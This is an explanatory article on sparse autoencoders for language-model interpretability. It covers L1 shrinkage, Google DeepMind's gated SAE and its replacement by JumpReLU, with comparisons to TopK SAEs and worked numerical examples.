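# Gated sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind and their replacement by JumpReLU

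## Sparse autoencoders and why their training shrinks activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, took up SAEs in 2023 to study language models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two new designs in 2024, the gated SAE in April and the JumpReLU SAE in July, and gave SAE research lower priority in March 2025. Both designs address a defect in the standard training method of 2023, in which the penalty that keeps the number of directions small also makes their coefficients too small.

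### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In some parts of the network each number is the output of one neuron, so the natural first attempt at interpreting an activation is to note which text makes each neuron fire.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars.

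The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, of which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration in small artificial networks. Suppose that each concept a network represents has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these nearly perpendicular directions can represent more concepts than it has neurons, but the concepts interfere with one another. When one is present, others with overlapping directions look slightly present too. If each concept is rare, overlapping ones seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

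Elhage and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a network to pass five concepts through two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. As they made the concepts rarer, the network stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles to each other. On this account, a neuron is polysemantic because many concept directions point partly along its axis.

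By late 2026 the premise was in dispute. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its classic examples. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but granted that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token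 but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

This bears on whether anyone needs SAEs but hardly affects how to train one well. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced the gated design, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) already allowed that the superposition hypothesis might be wrong, and said that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having anyway.

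### The baseline design

If concepts are directions, the job is to find the directions and then, for any given activation, to find the handful in use. Bricken and colleagues did this with an SAE whose design became the standard one, the baseline SAE. It has two steps. Write *x* for the activation, a list of *n* numbers:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset *b* from *x*, takes *M* weighted sums of what remains using the weights in the matrix *E*, and adds an adjustable constant from the list *c* to each sum. The ReLU function then replaces every negative result with zero. This leaves *M* numbers, most of them zero. Each is the activation of one latent (a "feature" in papers of the time), a learned unit with its own direction. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction, a column of the matrix *D*, by that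 latent's activation, adds up the results and adds *b* back. The sum, x̂, is the reconstruction of *x*.

The dictionary normally has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from 512 neurons. They wanted latents like one in a dictionary of 4,096 that responds mostly to text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the latent's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons.

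To train the SAE, one adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE. Every column of *D* must have length one, because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

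Sparse autoencoders are meant to have a low L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Ordinary training cannot minimise L0 directly because it relies on gradients, which measure how the loss changes when a weight moves very slightly. If an activation moves from 3 to 2.9, the number of active latents stays the same, so the gradient is zero. If it drops from just above zero to zero, the count changes by one in a single jump, where there is no gradient to use. As Bal (2026) notes in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, exact minimisation of L0 is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The classical substitute is the L1 penalty, which pulls every active latent towards zero with the same strength, whatever its size. The ReLU then outputs exactly zero for any latent pushed to zero or below.

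### Measuring an SAE

L0 measures sparsity; lower means sparser. The usual measure of fidelity, or how well the reconstruction can stand in for the original activation, is *loss recovered*. To compute it, one runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and records how well the model predicts text. Replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. For example, suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 3.0, rises to 7.0 with zeros, and is 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 3.8 of the 4.0 increase in loss, so its loss recovered is 95%.

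Replacing activations with zeros can damage a model badly, so an SAE can score a high percentage against that baseline and still do real harm. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that putting an SAE's reconstruction into the second layer of Pythia-70m, a small open model, raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

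Neither L0 nor fidelity means much alone, because an SAE can always gain fidelity by activating more latents. In Bal's experiment on a toy network whose true concepts are known, raising λ from 0.003 to 0.1 cut L0 from 14.7 to 4.4 and multiplied the reconstruction error by more than four. So researchers train a series of SAEs at different values of λ and plot fidelity against L0. This curve shows the sparsity-fidelity trade-off, and a design whose curve lies above another's at every L0 is a Pareto improvement on it.

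The curve is still a proxy, because it doesn't measure whether a person can make sense of the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory metric and did not find one. Of the four SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on Bal's toy network, the one with the worst reconstruction found more true concepts than the other three. It matched 77% of the concepts the network represented well, while the SAE with the smallest error matched 15%.

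### Where shrinkage comes from

The L1 penalty differs from L0 in one respect that turns out to matter. L0 charges a latent for being active at all, while L1 charges it for how active it is. The consequence is visible with a single latent. Let its true size on some input be *a*, and let *f* be the activation that the SAE assigns to it. The loss is

(a − f)² + λf

Its slope with respect to *f* is −2(a − f) + λ. Setting that to zero gives

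f = a − λ/2

or f = 0 where the formula would give a negative number. The best activation, as far as the loss is concerned, is always too small, and by the same amount each time. With λ = 1, a true 2 becomes 1.5, a true 1 becomes 0.5, and anything up to 0.5 disappears.

In the middle case, the correct activation, f = 1, has a reconstruction error of 0 and a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 1. Lowering f to 0.5 raises the error to 0.25 but cuts the penalty to 0.5, so the total loss falls to 0.75. A smaller λ moves the best activation closer to 1, but it stays below 1 for any λ above zero, because a slight decrease from 1 barely raises the squared error but reduces the penalty proportionally. Lowering f from 1 to 0.5 doesn't increase sparsity, since one latent is active either way.

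The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of latent activations. It reduces activations by a fixed amount, so smaller ones lose a larger share of their value. For example, a reduction of 0.5 removes a quarter of an activation of 2 and half of an activation of 1, which changes their ratio from 2:1 to 3:1. The decoder cannot compensate with longer direction vectors because their length is constrained to one.

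Statisticians had known about this effect for decades from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty, whose first S stands for "shrinkage". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested for it directly in SAEs by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then solving for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. The activations rose on average in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, but not in their own TopK design, which keeps the *k* largest values on each input and needs no penalty. Bal repeated the test on the toy network and found a 22.5% rise with L1 and almost no change with TopK.

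### Wright and Sharkey's repair

Wright and Sharkey drew interpretability researchers' attention to the problem in February 2024 with *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, which called it "feature suppression". Their derivation is the same as the one above, except that they divide the squared error by the activation's dimension *d*. With an L1 coefficient *c*, each active latent therefore loses *cd*/2, or about 0.51 at their experiment's settings of *c* = 0.002 and *d* = 512.

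They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m and divided the length of the reconstructions by the length of the originals. The ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and was almost exactly 1 in the last. Not all of the shortfall is shrinkage, because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, even an unbiased SAE would produce reconstructions somewhat shorter than its inputs if it were imperfect.

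The remedy was to take a trained SAE, give each latent an adjustable multiplier between encoder and decoder, and train a little longer without the L1 penalty. Wright and Sharkey tried several versions, varying how much of the SAE they retrained. Training only the multipliers reduced the squared error by 6% and recovered about 16% of the perplexity lost to the SAE's reconstructions. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a May 2024 paper, adopted much the same procedure.

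These are useful gains for very little training, but most of the error remained. One reason is that the encoder had to stay frozen, because whenever Wright and Sharkey trained any part of it without the penalty, far more latents became active and the sparsity was lost. The penalty's effects on the encoder from the original training therefore remained, including its effect on when each latent is active. A multiplier also cannot fully correct shrinkage, because shrinkage subtracts a constant. If a latent's true sizes on two inputs are 2 and 1, and shrinkage reduces them to 1.5 and 0.5, no single factor restores both. Multiplication also cannot restore a latent that the penalty has pushed to zero.

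According to the one-latent calculation, how often a latent is active should not affect how much it shrinks. But in the experiment, the more often a latent was active, the more fine-tuning scaled it up (a correlation of 0.79 on a logarithmic scale). Wright and Sharkey also describe regression dilution, an effect unrelated to the penalty, in which interference from other concepts adds noise to the encoder's input and so lowers the activations it learns. Adjusting the decoder does not fix this.

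Other researchers tried different sparsity penalties during training instead of correcting the shrinkage afterwards. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) lists two such groups, Jermyn and colleagues, and Riggs and Brinkmann.

Google DeepMind's team was working on the same problem. Nanda (2024) posted the team's first public progress update, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, on 19 April. The team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. It called the encoder "a weak function with a range of issues". In one experiment, the team discarded the encoder, kept the decoder's dictionary, and solved for the activations on each input. SAEs with a high L0 had better dictionaries than SAEs with a low L0, even when the team allowed only a few latents per input at that stage. Since a low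 L0 normally comes from a heavy penalty, this suggests that the penalty damages the directions as well as the activations, and rescaling the activations would not fix the directions. In the update, the team also promised a paper on a new architecture, the gated SAE, which it said "seems to be a moderate Pareto-improvement".

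## Gated sparse autoencoders, April 2024

In a baseline SAE, a latent is active if its activation is above zero, and the activation's value gives the size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that an L1 penalty is needed only for detecting which latents are active. When estimating size, the penalty only adds error. Their gated SAE computes the two separately and applies the penalty only to detection.

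Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the design on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 25 April 2024. They called it their team's "preferred way to train sparse autoencoders" and invited other researchers to adopt it or convince the team that doing so would be a bad idea. Neel Nanda, a co-author, commented that Rajamanoharan and Conmy had turned a blog post into the paper in two weeks, rerunning all the experiments.

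### Two paths through the encoder

Write *x* for the activation and *b* for the decoder's offset, as before. The gated encoder is

π = W_gate(x − b) + b_gate

g = 1 where π > 0, and 0 elsewhere

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + b_mag)

f = g × m, latent by latent

The gate path computes π, one number for each latent, and converts each number to 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. The magnitude path is an ordinary ReLU encoder. A latent's activation is the product of the two paths' outputs, so it is 0 whenever the gate is 0. The decoder is the same as in the baseline SAE.

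Two separate encoder matrices would make the whole SAE 50% larger. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each latent the same direction in both paths:

W_mag = exp(r_mag) W_gate

Here r_mag is one learned number per latent, and the exponential keeps the multiplier positive. With this sharing, a gated SAE adds only two parameters per latent, r_mag and a second bias, to a baseline SAE of the same width. The sharing also makes the gated encoder equivalent to a single encoder whose activation function jumps at a threshold. Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler design based on that function.

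Nanda gave a toy example of why the separation helps. Suppose a latent's weighted sum is about 2 when its concept is present (standard deviation 0.5) and about 0 when it is absent (standard deviation 1, because other concepts interfere). A ReLU measures size from the same point at which it switches on. If that point is 0, the sizes are right, but the latent is active half the time when the concept is absent. Moving the point to 1 cuts this to about 16%, but then a sum of 2 gives an output of 1. Doubling the output corrects that case but distorts others, since a sum of 1.5 gives 1 and a sum of 2.5 gives 3. A gated encoder can switch on at 1 and still measure from 0, so sums of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all keep their values. Nanda had not tested this explanation on a real model and warned that it "could be totally off".

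### The training loss

Keeping the baseline loss but applying its penalty to the gate's outputs, *g*, would not train b_gate, which sets how easily each latent switches on. Each output is 0 or 1, so the penalty would fall on L0 itself, but the gate's step function, like L0, gives no gradient to train with. The shared directions would still learn through the magnitude path.

The actual loss has three terms:

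‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ(sum of ReLU(π)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the usual squared error and trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The sparsity term, in the middle, is an L1 penalty on the positive part of π, where a gradient does exist. The auxiliary term decodes the positive part of π as if it were the latents' activations and measures the error. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which has the same weights but passes no gradient back to them, so it can improve the gate path without altering the dictionary.

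In the forum discussion of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, asked why the auxiliary term trains the gate to reconstruct *x* when the gate only has to indicate which latents are active. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that without the auxiliary term, the gate's only gradient would come from the sparsity term, and the easiest way to minimise that term is to switch every latent off. Marks accepted this but still disliked optimising for something nobody especially wants.

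Marks also observed that the sparsity and auxiliary terms add up to the baseline loss, except that the decoder is frozen. The gate path is in effect a baseline encoder, and Rajamanoharan confirmed that this was the intuition. Baseline training seemed good enough at teaching an encoder which latents are active, even though it shrinks their activations. Rajamanoharan acknowledged that a better auxiliary task, or a completely different loss, might exist.

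In the one-latent calculation with λ = 1, true sizes of 2, 1 and 0.4 produce gate values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The step function keeps only whether each value is positive, so the magnitude path can output 2 and 1 without shrinkage, but the 0.4 is still lost. The penalty therefore still affects which latents are active, and because the paths share weights, it can also affect the directions that the magnitude path uses.

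Each training step runs the decoder twice, so it takes 50% more compute. Total training time usually rises by much less, because a large part of it is spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

The step also causes problems after training. Some methods for tracing a model's computation, such as integrated gradients, estimate a latent's effect by adding up derivatives at points between two inputs. In the forum thread, Marks expected this to account for the jump if the points were close enough together. Nanda answered that a method that uses only derivatives misses the jump however many points it uses, and Marks agreed.

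### Comparison with baseline SAEs

Since a gated SAE costs up to 1.5 times as much to train, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared it with baseline SAEs that had 50% more latents, in most cases 196,608 against 131,072. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two widths, but the results tables and a forum comment by Nanda have them the right way round.) They used three language models:

- GELU-1L, a model with one layer, where the SAEs reconstructed neuron activations as in the work of Bricken and colleagues
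- Pythia-2.8B, at five layers
- Gemma-7B, at four layers

In the two larger models, they trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the output of the MLP (the block that contains the neurons), the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), and the residual stream (the running total to which every block adds its output). They trained each SAE on between 1.2 and 1.6 billion activations and evaluated the SAEs on over a million tokens of new text.

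At many sites, the gated SAEs reached the same fidelity with about half the L0. The table pairs individual SAEs from the paper that have nearly equal loss recovered.

| Site | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss recovered | Baseline: L0 | Baseline: loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, residual stream | 12.3 | 97.14% | 27.8 | 97.15% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, MLP output | 24.4 | 87.81% | 56.8 | 87.23% |
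| Gemma-7B, layer 20, attention output | 18.7 | 86.55% | 32.6 | 85.95% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, residual stream | 16.2 | 98.83% | 28.1 | 98.67% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP output | 12.4 | 70.76% | 22.0 | 70.73% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 12, attention output | 27.1 | 73.09% | 75.0 | 72.84% |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues later published the paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024 under a new title, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In that version, they added a comparison at equal width on GELU-1L, where the gated design's lead is even larger.

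In Pythia-2.8B the gated design was a Pareto improvement at every site. In Gemma-7B it did better at all but one of the MLP-output and residual-stream sites. The exception appears to be the MLP output at layer 27, where a baseline SAE recovered 95.05% of the loss at an L0 of 20.5 and a gated one recovered 94.14% at 20.3. At the same layer's attention output, both designs recovered more than 100% of the loss, which means the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with the original activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the text they used differed from Gemma's training data, and that at this site even replacing the activation with its average improved the predictions.

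Some of the baseline SAEs also had many dead latents. In Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 6, only 5% to 39% of their latents activated during the check for dead latents, compared with at least 94% in the gated SAEs with an L0 below 50. Some of the gap at that site may therefore come from baseline runs that trained badly. Layer 20 is a fairer test because the baseline SAE in the table's top row had 88% of its latents in use, and it still needed more than twice the L0 of the gated SAE.

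Leo Gao of OpenAI questioned the fidelity measure in the thread under Rajamanoharan and colleagues' post. Gao suggested that GPT-2 probably recovers 90% of GPT-4's loss when measured against zeroed activations. The table's top row shows that a high percentage can mean little, since both SAEs recovered 97% but raised Gemma-7B's prediction loss from 2.54 to 3.03. Nanda agreed that zeros were a "pretty sketchy" reference point but noted that a different one would rescale both designs' scores in the same way. The objection therefore weakens the claim that either SAE is faithful but does not change how the two designs rank.

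### Measuring shrinkage

To check whether the gate had removed shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined the *relative reconstruction bias*, γ. It is the single number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the originals:

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂ · x)

An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and shrinkage lowers γ below 1. If *x* is always 1 and the SAE always outputs 0.5, then γ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and dividing the output by 0.5 recovers *x*. Any imperfect SAE produces outputs that are slightly too short, even without bias. Unlike a plain comparison of lengths, γ does not count this difference, and Shah said in the forum thread that γ was invented for this reason.

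The formula in the first version of the paper was wrong. Marks showed that it gave 1/√3, or about 0.58, in the example above. Rajamanoharan traced the mistake to the derivation, corrected the definition and the formula, and redrew the graph. The error disappears when γ is exactly 1, so the finding about gated SAEs still held.

On GELU-1L, the gated SAEs had a γ close to 1, while the γ of the baseline SAEs fell further below 1 as λ rose. The larger models followed the same pattern. In Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 20, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 10.4 had a γ of 0.77, and one with an L0 of 27.8 had a γ of 0.88. The gated SAEs in that range of L0 all had a γ within 0.02 of 1. A few runs of both designs had a γ well above 1, the highest being 2.56 for a gated SAE with an L0 of 284.5.

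### Can people interpret the latents?

Better reconstruction is of little use if nobody can understand the latents, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded study of interpretability. Raters looked at the text on which a latent was active, tried to write an explanation, and marked the latent as interpretable ("Yes"), uninterpretable ("No") or "Maybe". Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each design. They did not know which SAE, site or layer a latent came from, except that a software problem forced the team to handle Gemma's attention latents separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues disclosed in the NeurIPS version that all the raters were authors or their colleagues.

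With "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave p = .060, which narrowly misses the usual .05 threshold for concluding that gated latents are more interpretable. The paper concluded that they are at least comparable.

The results behind that average differed between sites. Gated latents scored 0.40 higher on MLP outputs (p = .003), 0.05 higher on attention outputs and 0.07 lower on the residual stream. This is at most weak evidence that the sites differ, because there were so few latents per site and the raters seem to have applied somewhat different standards. The raters' task was also mainly to explain the text on which each latent was most active, so the results give little information about weaker activations. In the NeurIPS version, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added that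 interpretable latents might still be of little use for tracing or steering a model's computation.

### Where the improvement comes from

A gated SAE differs from a baseline one in several ways, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed them one at a time on GELU-1L. Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder made the trade-off worse, which supports keeping the L1 penalty from influencing the dictionary. Removing r_mag and giving the two paths completely separate weights each did slight harm, even though an SAE with separate weights can compute everything the shared version can and more. On this evidence, sharing weights does not reduce quality.

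The most informative experiment tested whether correcting shrinkage was enough to explain the gated SAE's advantage. The team trained a baseline SAE, froze it, and then learned only a multiplier and a shift for each latent's magnitude. The resulting "rescale and shift" SAE had the same architecture as a gated SAE and no longer shrank activations, but it kept the baseline's encoder and decoder directions. It performed slightly better than the baseline and much worse than the gated SAE. Correcting shrinkage therefore accounts for only a small part of the gated SAE's gain, and most of the gain must come from learning better directions.

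This also explains why Wright and Sharkey's multipliers recovered so little. When a commenter wondered whether a learned multiplier could replace the gate, Shah replied that the L1 penalty biases an SAE in many ways besides shrinkage. The step function limits the damage, he said, by taking only one bit per latent (on or off) from the numbers that the penalty has "tainted".

To test whether gated SAEs had learned better decoder directions, the team repeated its earlier experiment of discarding the encoder and searching for good activations directly. Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most levels of sparsity. However, the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was about as good as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. That baseline SAE was trained with such a light sparsity penalty that its own encoder activated too many latents. The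 gated encoder also came much closer to matching the direct search than the baseline encoder did, so much of the improvement seems to come from the encoder.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised, but did not test, a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Baseline SAEs tend to have many latents that are active at very low levels, which add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. A gate removes these low activations, but one could also remove them from a trained baseline SAE by setting every activation below a small threshold to zero.

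## JumpReLU replaces the gated design, July 2024 onwards

The two paths of a gated encoder share each latent's direction, so they differ only in how they scale and shift the same projection of the input. In an appendix to the April paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that the two paths are equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU activation function. In July the team used JumpReLU directly in a new SAE and trained it with a different loss.

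### One encoder with a threshold

Take a single latent, and let *u* be the activation's projection onto its gate direction. The gate is on when

u + b_gate > 0

and the magnitude path computes

z = exp(r_mag) u + b_mag

Since exp(r_mag) is positive, one can multiply the gate's condition by it and then add b_mag to both sides. The condition becomes z > θ, where

θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) b_gate

The latent therefore outputs z when z is above the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. (If θ is negative, the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU.)

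If exp(r_mag) = 2, b_gate = −1 and b_mag = 0.5, the threshold θ is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. A projection of 1.2 gives z = 2.9, which is above the threshold, so the latent outputs 2.9. A projection of 0.9 gives z = 2.3, which is below it, so the latent outputs 0, whereas an ordinary ReLU would output 2.3. The output jumps from 0 to 2.5 at the threshold and never falls between them, hence the name JumpReLU. The name comes from a 2019 paper by Erichson and colleagues on defending networks against adversarial attacks.

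A JumpReLU SAE has one more parameter per latent than a baseline SAE, the threshold, while a gated SAE has two more. The gated SAE's extra parameter makes no difference to what the SAE can compute after training, so the change from the gated design in April to JumpReLU in July was mainly a change in how the SAEs were trained.

### Penalising the count itself

The new loss has two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

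The second term is an L0 penalty, for which the L1 penalty had been a substitute. If a latent has a true size of *a*, keeping it on adds a penalty of λ whatever its activation is, so the best activation is *a*, which leaves no error. Switching it off adds a² in error and no penalty. Keeping it on therefore gives a lower loss only if a² is greater than λ.

With λ = 0.25, the cut-off is 0.5. A true value of 0.4 becomes 0, because the squared error from dropping it (0.16) is less than the penalty for keeping it (0.25). A true value of 2 stays at 2. The L1 penalty in the earlier example, with λ = 1, had the same cut-off but reduced the 2 to 1.5.

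The L0 penalty provides no gradient for the encoder's weights or the dictionary, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not add one. Those parameters learn only from the reconstruction error, while the thresholds control sparsity. In a gated SAE, by contrast, the L1 penalty acts on the directions that the two paths share. The L0 penalty also doesn't depend on the length of the decoder's columns, so that length doesn't strictly need to be fixed at one. The team kept that constraint in its experiments and later found that dropping it didn't change the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

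### How the threshold learns

The thresholds have no ordinary gradient either. Suppose a latent's threshold is 2.5 and z is 2.9 or 2.3 on some input. Moving the threshold to 2.51 changes neither the latent's activation nor the number of active latents, so the loss stays the same.

Over a large dataset, however, the average loss does change. On some inputs z lies between 2.5 and 2.51, and moving the threshold switches the latent off on all of them. Training needs only the gradient of this average, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived:

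gradient for θ = (A − λ) × p(θ)

*A* is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off on an input where z is exactly at the threshold, and λ is the penalty saved by switching it off. p(θ) is the density of z at the threshold, which determines how many inputs a small change in the threshold affects. When *A* exceeds λ, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold; when λ is larger, training raises it.

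In the one-latent example, switching off the latent at the threshold adds θ² to the error. The gradient is (θ² − 0.25) × p(θ), which is negative when θ is below 0.5 and positive when θ is above 0.5. Training therefore moves the threshold to 0.5, the cut-off found earlier.

For a real SAE, *A* is the average of

2θ d · (x − x̂)

over inputs at the threshold, where *d* is the latent's direction in the decoder and x̂ counts the latent as half on. A finite batch will rarely contain an input exactly at the threshold, so the team used inputs close to it. They set a window of width ε centred on the threshold. Each input inside the window contributes 2θ d · (x − x̂) − λ, and every other input contributes 0. Adding these up and dividing by Nε, where N is the number of inputs in the batch, gives the estimate. Statisticians know this method as kernel density estimation.

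Suppose the threshold in the one-latent example is 0.3, the window is 0.02 wide, and 4 of 1,000 inputs fall inside it, two on each side of the threshold. Just above the threshold, the latent is on and the reconstruction is perfect, so each input contributes 0 − 0.25. Just below it, the latent is off and each input contributes about 0.18 − 0.25. The total is −0.64, and dividing by 1,000 × 0.02 gives −0.032. If the density is 0.2, the exact formula also gives (0.09 − 0.25) × 0.2 = −0.032. The gradient is negative, so training raises the threshold.

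The SAE uses the real step when it computes its output. When the training software computes gradients, it instead uses an artificial slope inside the window, −θ/ε for the JumpReLU and −1/ε for the count of active latents. This is an old technique called a straight-through estimator, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that here it produces exactly the kernel density estimate of the true gradient.

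*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a wide window biases the estimate and produces SAEs that are sparse but less faithful. A narrow window catches so few inputs that the estimate is mostly noise, and the thresholds may not train at all. A width of 0.001 worked well across layers and sites, provided the team first rescaled the activations to an average squared length of one.

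### Comparison with gated and TopK SAEs

In June 2024, between the two Google DeepMind papers, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Its encoder keeps only the *k* largest values on each input, so the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The main loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that the TopK SAE's fidelity was comparable to that of gated SAEs.

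They also worked on dead latents, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead.

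TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however simple or complicated the activation is, and needs a partial sort to find the *k* largest values. JumpReLU avoids both drawbacks because it compares each latent only with that latent's own threshold. Its training also has no auxiliary term, so it avoids the second decoder pass that adds compute to gated training.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the three designs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Every SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. The team trained gated SAEs with the original loss and with a modified one that didn't need periodic resets of dead latents. The two versions had similar trade-off curves, although the original loss left around 40% of latents dead at layer 20.

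The team measured fidelity by the raw increase in the language model's prediction loss. This avoids a weakness that Gao had pointed out in the "loss recovered" metric, which can be high even when the reconstructions make the model much worse. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 using the SAE's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

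At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than gated ones. They were at least as faithful as TopK SAEs, and often slightly more so. The results were similar at all three sites.

The team then checked whether the better reconstructions came with latents that were harder to interpret. Five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings, and this time they saw examples from the full range of each latent's activations. They gave the three designs similar ratings, though 135 ratings per design may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

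The automated test was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent from example text, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but the variation within each design was much larger than this difference. The test was also fairly easy, because the model made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanation. Even an SAE with random weights scored above zero on average, though well below the trained ones.

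Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU SAEs "a mild improvement" over existing methods, taking the more efficient training into account. That seems right, since they had tested one model thoroughly, with similar preliminary results on the Pythia models, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how well their measures predicted usefulness in practice.

### High-frequency latents

One disadvantage of JumpReLU SAEs was that, like TopK SAEs, they had more high-frequency latents than gated SAEs. These latents, which were active on more than 10% of tokens, tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of any SAE, or fewer than 79 latents out of 131,000, but a researcher would meet them more often than that share suggests. In an SAE with an L0 below 100, 70 such latents would account for at least 7 of the latents active on an average token.

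The gated SAEs' advantage depended on the frequency threshold used. They had about as many latents active on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did, and considerably more when L0 was high.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why an L0 penalty allows high-frequency latents. The average L0 is the sum of the latents' frequencies, so one latent active on 20% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as twenty latents active on 1% each. Training will favour the single latent if it helps the reconstruction more than the twenty would. The same argument applies to TopK, which also constrains only the total.

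In a footnote, *Jumping Ahead* had raised the possibility that gated SAEs were already close to the best trade-off any SAE could reach without high-frequency latents. If so, JumpReLU's lead would come from its high-frequency latents, and removing them would push its curve back towards the gated one.

Smith and colleagues' experiment tests this conjecture, though they did not present it that way. They added a term to the L0 penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. One penalty of this kind is proportional to p + p²/s, where *p* is the latent's frequency and *s* is a chosen scale. With *s* at 10%, the penalty is 1.1 times the ordinary L0 penalty for a latent active on 1% of tokens, and six times for one active on half of all tokens. Adding such a term is easy with JumpReLU because the straight-through estimator also provides a gradient for frequency. It is hard to see where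 the term would go in TopK.

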